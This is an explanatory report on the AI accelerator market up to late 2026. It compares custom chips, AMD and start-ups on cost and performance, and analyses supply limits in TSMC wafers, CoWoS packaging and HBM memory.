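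Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 sells for more than $20,000. Amazon does more of the design work itself than Google does, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. The $4,000 is a per-chip cost, so it probably excludes salaries at Annapurna, which are a fixed cost.

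Most of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by February 2026 are used by one customer, Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that about a million were running at the end of 2025 in Project Rainier, a pair of data centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. About 714,000 were in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world, so Trainium works for frontier AI. But with one dominant customer, it's hard to tell how well the chip would suit companies that get less help from Amazon's engineers.

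Trainium3 has been available since December 2025, and Amazon said in February 2026 that customers were using it for real work. Each chip does about 2.5 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, nearly twice as much as Trainium2, and has 144 gigabytes of memory. Up to 144 chips can work as one system, connected through switches instead of only to their neighbours. As of February, Amazon had not said how many it had installed. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 in 2025, which would be about an eighth of the number of Trainium2 chips in use.

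Amazon has also announced Trainium4, which will support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft announced its first, Maia 100, in 2023. Its successor, Maia 200, went into use in January 2026 at a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, and Microsoft said a site near Phoenix would be next. Microsoft says Maia 200 delivers more than 10 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and has 216 gigabytes of HBM, which puts it close to Google's 8t on paper. Microsoft designed the chip for inference and says it delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was already using. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) says Maia 200 is gaining more traction than Microsoft's earlier effort, but gives no number of chips.

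Meta has used its MTIA chips in its data centres for several years, mainly to rank posts and choose advertisements. This was an easier starting point because the models are smaller than a chatbot's and the workload is enormous and steady. In March 2026, Meta set out plans for four more versions, the later ones intended for generative AI and due in 2027. It still relies on other companies' chips for its largest models, and Peddie reports that it was in advanced talks to use TPUs.

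OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled an inference chip called Jalapeño in June 2026. It is about as large as a single die can be, and the companies disclosed few other details (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). They said they developed it in nine months, which is remarkably short for a leading chip. But they had already been working together for 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025, so the nine months probably cover only part of the work. In late October 2026, OpenAI still planned to install the first chips by the end of the year, so Jalapeño had no record in use yet.

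### From Google's own data centres to everyone else's

For years, customers outside Google could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google now also sells TPUs for customers' own data centres and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms and universities.

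Anthropic is the most important of them. It already trains and runs its Claude models partly on TPUs, and Broadcom will supply it with much more capacity from 2027, according to *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* (Tom's Hardware). In *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, Parekh (2026) calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that about half of the company's spending commitments for computing power are linked to TPUs.

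Two other large deals were only plans in late 2026. The Information reported in October that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs. OpenAI had rented some in 2025 and then said it had no plans to use them widely, so the report alone might be weak evidence. But Parekh points out that OpenAI was also advertising for an engineer to lead the adapting of its best models to TPUs, for training as well as inference. Oracle said in the same week that it would offer the 8t and 8i TPUs in its cloud from 2027, which would make it the first big cloud company other than Google to do so.

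Outside customers pay more for TPUs than Google does. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a gross margin of about 30% on its TPU sales. If Google pays Broadcom $12,000 for an Ironwood chip and adds that margin, the customer pays about $17,100 for a chip that costs around $5,000 to make. Broadcom and Google together then keep about 70% of the price, almost as much as Nvidia's 75%. This is only a rough guide because real sales include racks and networking, but it suggests that most of the saving from a custom chip goes to the company that owns the design.

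While chips are scarce, each TPU that Google sells to Anthropic or OpenAI is one that its own lab can't use to compete with them. But higher sales spread the design cost over more chips, and more outside programmers will write software for TPUs. Software is the biggest obstacle to wider use, according to Third Bridge, because most developers are used to PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA. Google has responded with a version of PyTorch that runs directly on TPUs.

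Google still buys from Nvidia, too. It was among the first customers for Rubin racks, because many of its cloud customers want Nvidia's chips.

### Are custom chips really cheaper?

Google's own figures don't show how its chips compare with other companies' on price. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September that the company offered 2.7 times better prices for training and 80% better prices for inference, and said this set it apart from other providers. But Gupta and Mugazambi give the same two numbers as the eighth-generation TPU's gains over its predecessor, Ironwood. Amazon does compare Trainium2 with Nvidia-based servers and claims 30 to 40% better price-performance, but it sets the prices of both.

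Outside estimates also suggest that custom chips cost less for the same computing power. At an estimated $12,000 per chip, Google's Ironwood costs about $5,200 per H100-equivalent, less than a third of the $17,000 that Epoch AI's prices imply for Nvidia's B300. But the Ironwood figure excludes networking and is what Google pays, so the gap would be smaller for other buyers.

A better comparison includes servers, networking, electricity and buildings, which cost roughly the same whichever chip is used. Peddie reports that the total cost of an Ironwood chip is 44% lower than that of a comparable GB200. SemiAnalysis published the same figure in November 2025 for chips Google uses itself, and estimated a saving of about 30% for an outside customer. Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed is 8% lower than a GB200's, so the savings per unit of peak computing power are about 39% for Google and 24% for an outside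 customer.

Nvidia disputes that such comparisons favour its rivals. In November 2025, it said it was "a generation ahead of the industry" and that its chips offered better performance and could run every AI model. It has a point about flexibility, because its chips are easier than TPUs to reprogram and rent out. A company with a million TPUs would have a problem if a new type of model ran badly on them. The cost estimates also rely heavily on peak speeds, which don't show how much useful work a chip does.

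Anthropic's spending commitments are probably better evidence than any of these estimates. It uses all three companies' chips, knows what each costs per token, and has committed about half of its future spending to TPUs. But it needs more computing power than any one supplier can easily provide, so it might buy TPUs even if they were no cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

All these cost estimates are for chips that came before Rubin. Google's 8t has 36% of Rubin's peak speed at 4 bits, so it must cost less than 36% as much, including its share of the data centre, to be cheaper for the same peak computing power. For a model that trains in 16 bits, where Rubin improved much less, Google's chip could cost more than 36% as much and still be better value.

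## AMD and the start-ups

AMD is the only company besides Nvidia that sells GPUs to most of the leading American AI developers. Its data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Nvidia's data-centre revenue was almost 13 times as large, and AMD's figure includes its EPYC server CPUs, so the gap in accelerators is even wider. Many start-ups also sell AI chips, mostly for inference. A few have made chips that are faster than GPUs by giving up most of a GPU's memory.

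### More memory, lower margins and full racks

AMD tries to match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips while offering more memory and charging less. *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 50% more than Nvidia's Rubin, and does up to 40 PFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. Rubin does 35 PFLOP/s.

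In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model with one gigabyte of cache per conversation, an MI455X has room for 362 conversations and a Rubin chip for 218. But AMD lists a bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second, barely more than Rubin's 19.2, so with both chips full, each conversation would run more slowly on the MI455X. The MI455X's total output would be only about 13% higher. The extra memory is worth more to a buyer who can use it to run a very large model on fewer chips.

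AMD's gross margin was 56% in the quarter, and it expects about 55% in the next one (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*). At a 56% margin, a product that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $22,700, compared with nearly $40,000 at Nvidia's margin. This is only a rough guide to accelerator prices because AMD's margin also covers CPUs and PC chips.

Before 2026, AMD had no equivalent to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. This put it at a serious disadvantage on mixture-of-experts models, which send a lot of data between chips. Wccftech reported a comparison in which Nvidia's GB200 rack produced 28 times as many tokens per GPU as AMD's MI355X when each user received 75 tokens per second. AMD replied to a similar comparison by Nvidia in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), saying that the MI355X often equals or beats Nvidia's GB300 rack when both run in the same mode. Both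 claims can be true, because a small server falls behind mainly when the model is large and each token must be produced quickly.

AMD's Helios rack joins 72 MI455X chips with 31 terabytes of HBM, 50% more than a Rubin rack. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for the rack, or $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU. *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD leads on computing power per GPU but not per rack, which is odd because both racks hold 72 GPUs. One possible explanation is that the rack comparison uses Nvidia's figure of 50 PFLOP/s per chip, which depends on skipping zeros.

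Kovar reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all had their first Helios racks running by early November. The full orders are much larger. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) says Anthropic plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips, and Peake lists commitments of 6 gigawatts each from OpenAI and Meta, both of which can earn AMD shares as they buy chips. AMD expects customers to install about 3 gigawatts in 2027 and its total revenue to grow by more than 80%. But most of these sales are still plans, and 박 cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing its first systems.

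### Can AMD's software keep up?

ROCm is AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA. For years it was the main reason AMD's chips performed below their specifications. In one independent test, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, less than half its advertised 1,307 trillion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. It was slower in practice than Nvidia's H100, even though its advertised peak speed was a third higher.

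Meta has since made AMD's chips perform better by adapting its models and software to them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips. CUDA code translated for AMD's chips may run slowly. For example, a kernel written for Nvidia's groups of 32 threads can waste capacity on AMD's hardware, which runs threads in groups of 64. Meta's engineers redesigned the models to use the MI350X's larger memory and wrote a program that predicts the best way to divide each matrix multiplication. They also used AI agents to compile the translated code and fix errors until it worked. These changes made training up to 1.5 times faster than a direct translation, and on average the MI350X reached 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200.

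That result is a little too favorable to AMD, and some of the paper's authors work there. Meta caps its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that air can cool them, but it runs the MI350X at 1,000. Per watt of those limits, AMD's chip did about 24% less work. Recommendation models also differ from chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues leave the detailed results for language models to a later paper. They report that Meta runs inference on hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, so AMD's software is good enough for one very large customer with many engineers.

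Smaller customers depend more on software that works without changes, and here the tests are mixed:

- **February 2026:** The MI355X did well with single optimisations but much worse when engineers combined several, according to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis' InferenceX tests.
- **July 2026:** Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found the MI355X 30% and 27% faster than the B200 on two models and 14% slower on a third, where it caught up only with many simultaneous users.
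- **August 2026:** In a replay of real coding-agent sessions, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar when the B200 ran vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. On 21 August, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.
- **September 2026:** In the MLPerf Inference benchmark, a cluster of 512 MI355X chips had the highest total output on the model DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 GPUs, so this says little about speed per chip. Nvidia led on gpt-oss-120B.

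AMD's main advantage in these results is price. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) reports average on-demand rental prices of $4.71 an hour for an MI355X and $7.80 for a B200, based on several cloud companies' prices in July. At those prices, AMD's chip would produce tokens for about 30% less even on the model where it was 14% slower. But its largest speed advantage came with ATOM, AMD's own serving program, and SemiAnalysis reports that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production.

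The first results for the MI455X look stronger. AMD says the chip produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published figure for Rubin (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). But AMD chose the comparison, and the test had no deadline for individual answers, which suits a chip with a lot of memory.

Analysts disagree about how long Nvidia's software advantage will last. In SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), Bob O'Donnell says AI tools for rewriting CUDA code are weakening that advantage, while Sarbjeet Johal answers that AMD can't make up for 18 years of libraries in one or two years. The August test supports both views. AMD had caught up on one widely used program, but Nvidia and its partners needed only a software update to get ahead again.

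Intel is far behind Nvidia and AMD. Its Gaudi 3 accelerator has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.7 terabytes per second, only slightly more than the H100's. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for Gaudi chips, and Huxiu describes its success with accelerators as limited. In September's MLPerf round, Intel entered a workstation GPU and a CPU. Its foundry and packaging businesses currently matter more to the chip race than its accelerators do.

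### Why inference suits more than one kind of chip

The two phases of inference, processing the prompt and generating the answer, need different things from a chip. In SemiAnalysis' coding-agent test, the median prompt had 88,000 tokens and the median answer had 413. The model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

- **Reading the prompt (prefill):** 2 × 49 billion × 88,000 is about 8.6 thousand trillion operations. At 5 PFLOP/s, they take 1.7 seconds.
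- **Writing the answer (decode):** The arithmetic for 413 tokens takes only 0.008 seconds. But the chip has to read 49 gigabytes of weights for each token, or about 20 terabytes in all, which takes 2.5 seconds.

Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed would nearly halve the time it takes to process a prompt but barely shorten the time it takes to write the answer, a phase called decode. Operators can therefore run the two phases on separate machines, with one group of chips processing prompts and sending the finished key-value cache to another group that writes the answers. A start-up can then sell a chip that is good only at decode and leave prompt processing to GPUs.

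GPUs are particularly weak when a single user wants a very fast answer. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so each token cost about 30 times as much. Some customers will pay for the extra speed, and AI companies have begun to charge more for "fast modes".

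Bandwidth explains only part of the problem. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second, and the model GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, so bandwidth should allow roughly 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest result with ordinary software was 256 tokens per second. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of separate kernels, and starting and stopping each one takes time. HBM bandwidth has grown two- or threefold with each generation, but the delay before the first data arrive hasn't improved.

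### Memory on the chip itself

Cerebras and Groq avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM on the processor. Each bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, so a normal-sized chip can fit very little of it.

| | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB (HBM) | 19.2 TB/s | 1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB (SRAM) | 21,000 TB/s | 2 |
| Groq's first LPU | 0.23 GB (SRAM) | 80 TB/s | 305 |

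Cerebras gets more SRAM by making a chip from almost an entire wafer. The WSE-3 has about 900,000 cores, each with some of the memory next to its arithmetic units. A foundry normally cuts a wafer into separate chips, partly because every wafer has defects and cutting it means they ruin only the chips that contain them. Cerebras handles defects by including spare cores and routing data around the faulty ones.

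In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's service running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens per second per user. An Nvidia Blackwell system reached about 1,000 and Groq about 550. According to SemiAnalysis, Cerebras serves a 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could.

The drawback of this speed is limited memory capacity. A WSE-3 covers about 460 square centimetres, roughly the silicon area of the processor dies in 29 Blackwell GPUs. Those GPUs would have 5.6 terabytes of HBM, more than 120 times the wafer's memory. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, so at 8 bits it needs at least ten wafers. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 19 even at 4 bits, while three Rubin chips could hold it. Agents also need large caches, which take up more memory.

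Groq's LPU (language processing unit) system spreads a model over hundreds of small chips. Its compiler schedules every movement of data in advance, to the exact clock cycle, so the chips don't have to stop and check whether the data have arrived. In early 2024 Groq used 576 chips to run Llama 2 70B, and Artificial Analysis measured 241 tokens per second, more than twice the speed of other services. An operator must buy all those chips before it can serve its first user, and it can earn back the money only by keeping them busy or charging more for speed.

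Neither design needs HBM or the packaging that attaches it, so both avoid two of the industry's worst shortages. This advantage has grown as supplies have tightened.

### Who found customers

Cerebras has come furthest as an independent company. In January 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 750 megawatts of computing power through 2028, in a deal reported at more than $10 billion, and it now runs some of OpenAI's models. Its third-quarter revenue rose 55% to $211 million, but it still made a loss, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about 500 times as much revenue. Cerebras's shares rose 17% after it announced those results and a deal with Microsoft, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

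In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and much of its staff in a deal reported at about $20 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Groq kept its cloud service and nominally remained a separate company, but Nvidia now sells chips based on its design. Nvidia may have wanted to fill a gap in its own products, to keep the technology from a competitor, or both.

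AMD made a similar purchase in November 2026, when it completed its takeover of Taalas. This Canadian start-up builds the weights of one model into the circuits of a chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026) reports that Taalas had raised $219 million and claimed its chips produce results thousands of times faster than a GPU. AMD is paying about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on Taalas meeting certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

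Other start-ups did much worse. The British company Graphcore raised about $700 million and was once worth $2.8 billion, but SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. Untether AI of Toronto closed in 2025, and AMD hired some of its engineers.

### So many suppliers, so few customers

Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Huxiu. The firm reports in *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026) that the number of suppliers has grown by 267% since 2012 and investors have put in more than $31 billion, but the number of customers hasn't grown to match. That $31 billion averages about $200 million per company, and would cover Nvidia's operating expenses for about ten months.

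The market has few large buyers. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and all of them except Oracle design their own chips. Smaller buyers can't test 150 different chips, and they rarely spend enough to justify moving their software to an unfamiliar one. Many also want proof that a supplier will survive long enough to make a second and third generation, but a start-up often needs their orders to pay for the next design.

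Cerebras avoids part of this problem by running its chips itself and selling the output. Customers send prompts over the internet and don't have to write software for the hardware. Its revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled in a year to $142 million, while its hardware revenue fell from $97 million to $69 million. But Cerebras has to pay for the machines and data centres before the service brings in any revenue, which takes far more money than designing a chip.

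Jon Peddie Research adds that most founders admitted they would not catch Nvidia and turned to chips for devices instead. The number of companies competing for data centres is therefore far smaller than 150.

### Will specialised chips keep their place?

The argument for the start-ups is that their hardware can be faster than GPUs and that customers will pay for speed. Better software can bring a GPU closer to the limit set by its HBM, but only different hardware can raise that limit. An agent that takes hundreds of steps in a row finishes much sooner if each step is faster, so demand for speed should grow as companies use more agents. Nvidia and AMD also wouldn't have spent billions on Groq and Taalas if they thought GPUs could do everything well.

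SemiAnalysis argues that most buyers will be better off with faster software on GPUs they already own. A program called TileRT combines a model's thousands of kernels into one that never stops running. On eight B200s, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second with long prompts, compared with 181 for the best earlier GPU result. It can serve only one user at a time, but Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it in commercial services. When demand for fast answers drops, the operator can give the same GPUs other work, which isn't possible with a chip that does only fast decode.

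Suppose a specialised machine produces fast tokens at half the cost of a GPU when both are fully used. If demand keeps the specialised machine busy only 40% of the time, each token costs 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25 times as much as on a fully used GPU. The specialised machine is cheaper than the fully used GPU only if it is busy more than half the time.

Changes in model design make specialized chips hard to plan. Designing a chip takes a year or more, and buyers want to use it for several years, while a leading model can be out of date within months. Taalas is the extreme case, since its first chip runs a small version of Llama 3.1, a model that was already two years old when AMD agreed to buy the company. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2026, replaces most of the standard attention layers (the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens) with a type that stores a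 fixed amount of data instead of a growing cache. GPU owners needed new kernels to run it well, but a chip with circuits built around the older method could have become much less useful.

Such changes can also help specialised chips. For example, a model with a smaller cache fits more easily into SRAM, so Kimi K3 might suit Cerebras better than earlier Kimi models did. TileRT has a similar weakness to these chips, because its developers have to prepare it separately for each model. In August it supported only a few models, and the version of GLM that SemiAnalysis tested was already a generation old.

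AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models. Specialised chips could still be a profitable minority, probably installed alongside GPUs. AMD is planning for this, and in July 2026 it agreed to build Cerebras's chips into its own systems by the end of the year.

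## What limits the number of chips that can be made and used

Nearly every leading accelerator needs three inputs that few factories can supply: processor dies cut from TSMC's logic wafers, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators the industry can finish. In late 2026 all three are scarce, and HBM is probably the scarcest. Finished accelerators then need electricity and data-centre space, which can also run short.

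### The scarcest input sets the output

Suppose, for illustration, that an accelerator uses two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, as Rubin does, and that suppliers can provide these amounts each month:

| Input | Monthly supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 400,000 | 200,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | 150,000 packages | 150,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 960,000 stacks | 120,000 accelerators |

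The industry can make 120,000 accelerators a month, limited by the supply of memory. Doubling TSMC's packaging capacity alone would not raise output. Doubling the memory supply alone would raise it to 150,000, the most that current packaging capacity allows. Doubling both would raise it to 200,000, the most that the supply of dies allows.

Designers can also use less of the scarce part in each accelerator. With six stacks per accelerator instead of eight, the same supply of memory would be enough for 160,000 accelerators, but each would have a quarter less memory.

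### Yield, and why HBM uses so much silicon

Yield is the share of products that work. In a simple model, defects fall on a wafer at random and any defect ruins the die it hits:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area of the die)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of one-square-centimetre dies would work, but only 45% of dies would work at Blackwell's size, which is close to eight square centimetres. Designers save many of the flawed dies by including spare cores, and Nvidia's B200 has 12 of them.

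Losses build up when manufacturers combine parts. If each layer of an HBM stack has a 99% chance of working, about 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks will work. Failures in final packaging are the most expensive, because they can ruin good dies and memory together. TSMC's CoWoS packaging yields are above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), so TSMC can't package many more chips just by reducing waste.

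HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. Part of each die has to hold the vertical connections and the circuits that drive them, and HBM4's extra data wires take up more room. Stacking the dies wastes more silicon, since one bad layer can spoil the good ones.

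At those ratios, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin chip use as much wafer area as 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Memory makers therefore have to give up a lot of ordinary memory to make a little more HBM, and this has become less attractive as DRAM prices have risen. Some rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM, so Chiam and colleagues expected that accelerator companies would have to pay more for extra HBM.

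### From packaging to memory and wafers

Packaging was the first of the three to hold up production. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly. The table shows estimates for the end of each year. The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The 2026 figure is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Chen (2026) describes the 2027 figure as market chatter in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The last figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting.

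| Year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (forecast) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (reported) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (reported plan) |

The packaging shortage eased in 2025, but HBM became scarcer. New chips such as Nvidia's B300 carried much more memory, and the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The shortage would have been worse if US export controls had not cut off China, a major buyer until then. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024.

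Logic wafers were easier to get in those years because AI used a small share of them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones and PCs used much of the rest, so an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding Apple or Qualcomm.

This changed in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their newest chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. In their example, moving a quarter of the 2026 wafers used for phone chips to AI would allow about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. In 2027, if AI already uses 86% of the wafers, taking all the rest would increase its supply by only 16%.

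### Where the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's 12% and SemiAnalysis' 60% measure different things. Epoch AI counts accelerators from four companies in 2025 as a share of all wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. SemiAnalysis counts only the 3-nanometre node in 2026 and includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers.

AI companies would use nearly all the world's HBM even if it were plentiful, because hardly anyone else needs it, so a large share doesn't prove scarcity. Refused orders are better evidence. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and that analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million to 3 million because of packaging constraints.

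Sources disagree about how tight packaging was in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues called it "tight but easing" and said TSMC was planning its packaging around the supply of 3-nanometre wafers, since extra packaging would be useless without dies. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who was in a better position to know, said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

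CNAS says that electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI points to packaging and then memory. Both could be right, because Epoch AI is explaining how many chips the industry could make, while CNAS is explaining how much computing power AI companies could install.

### What rental prices add

Rental prices show, independently of estimates of factory capacity, that computing power is scarce. Normally an old chip gets cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. At the recent pace of improvement in performance per dollar, the rent on an H100 would have to fall by about a third each year for the chip to stay competitive. But CNAS reports that in spring 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. The rent on Nvidia's newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March, according to Silicon Data figures that CNAS cites.

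Prices like these can't show which input is in short supply, because rents would also rise if there were plenty of chips but too few data centres with power to run them.

### The position in late 2026

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity was still short in September. In October, TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). TrendForce had expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% during the year.

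The outlook for wafer supply has worsened. In April, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026). Wei also said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded (Yicai, *台积电季度净利润创新高*, 2026).

Memory seems to be in even shorter supply. SK Hynix said in October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

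Requests are a poor measure of a shortage because buyers who expect to get only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for advanced wafers at about three times what the company could produce, which would make wafers scarcer than memory.

Customers' efforts to save memory are more convincing evidence of a shortage. Some plan to move from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones, and SK Hynix says they are trying to build more accelerators from a limited supply. The same number of memory dies makes 50% more stacks at eight layers than at twelve, but unless the dies improve, each stack holds a third less, a reduction few buyers would accept if memory were easy to get.

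Profits also support this conclusion. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter, compared with about 59% at TSMC. But TSMC could probably charge more than it does. Wei told investors in July that customers wouldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, and joked that he was jealous of the memory makers' margins.

TechSoda's research note argues that Nvidia's approval of each supplier's memory is now a bigger bottleneck than factory capacity. Nvidia certified all three makers' HBM4 in June. Certification affects which company gets the orders, but if all three can sell everything they make, it has much less effect on how many accelerators the industry can build.

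### Why factories can't catch up quickly

Building a chip plant takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. The slowest part is often the clean room, where the air has to be almost free of dust because a single speck can ruin a chip. TSMC says it needs five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process such as its 1.4-nanometre A14, build the capacity for it and reach high-volume production.

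Chen said in July that packaging equipment takes only about seven to nine months to arrive. This helps explain why TSMC could increase its CoWoS packaging capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its total wafer capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year, 박 reports. The computing power the industry sells has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, because newer chips do more work per wafer and wafers have shifted from other products to AI chips.

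Companies could have started building earlier, but past gluts made them cautious. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders, then couldn't get enough chips when sales recovered. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers ordered the same chips twice to be safe, and chipmakers expanded to meet demand that these duplicate orders had inflated. The memory industry has had such cycles for decades, and has gone from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones now.

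As a result, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. TSMC's investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. Starting more plants in 2023 would have eased the shortage in 2026.

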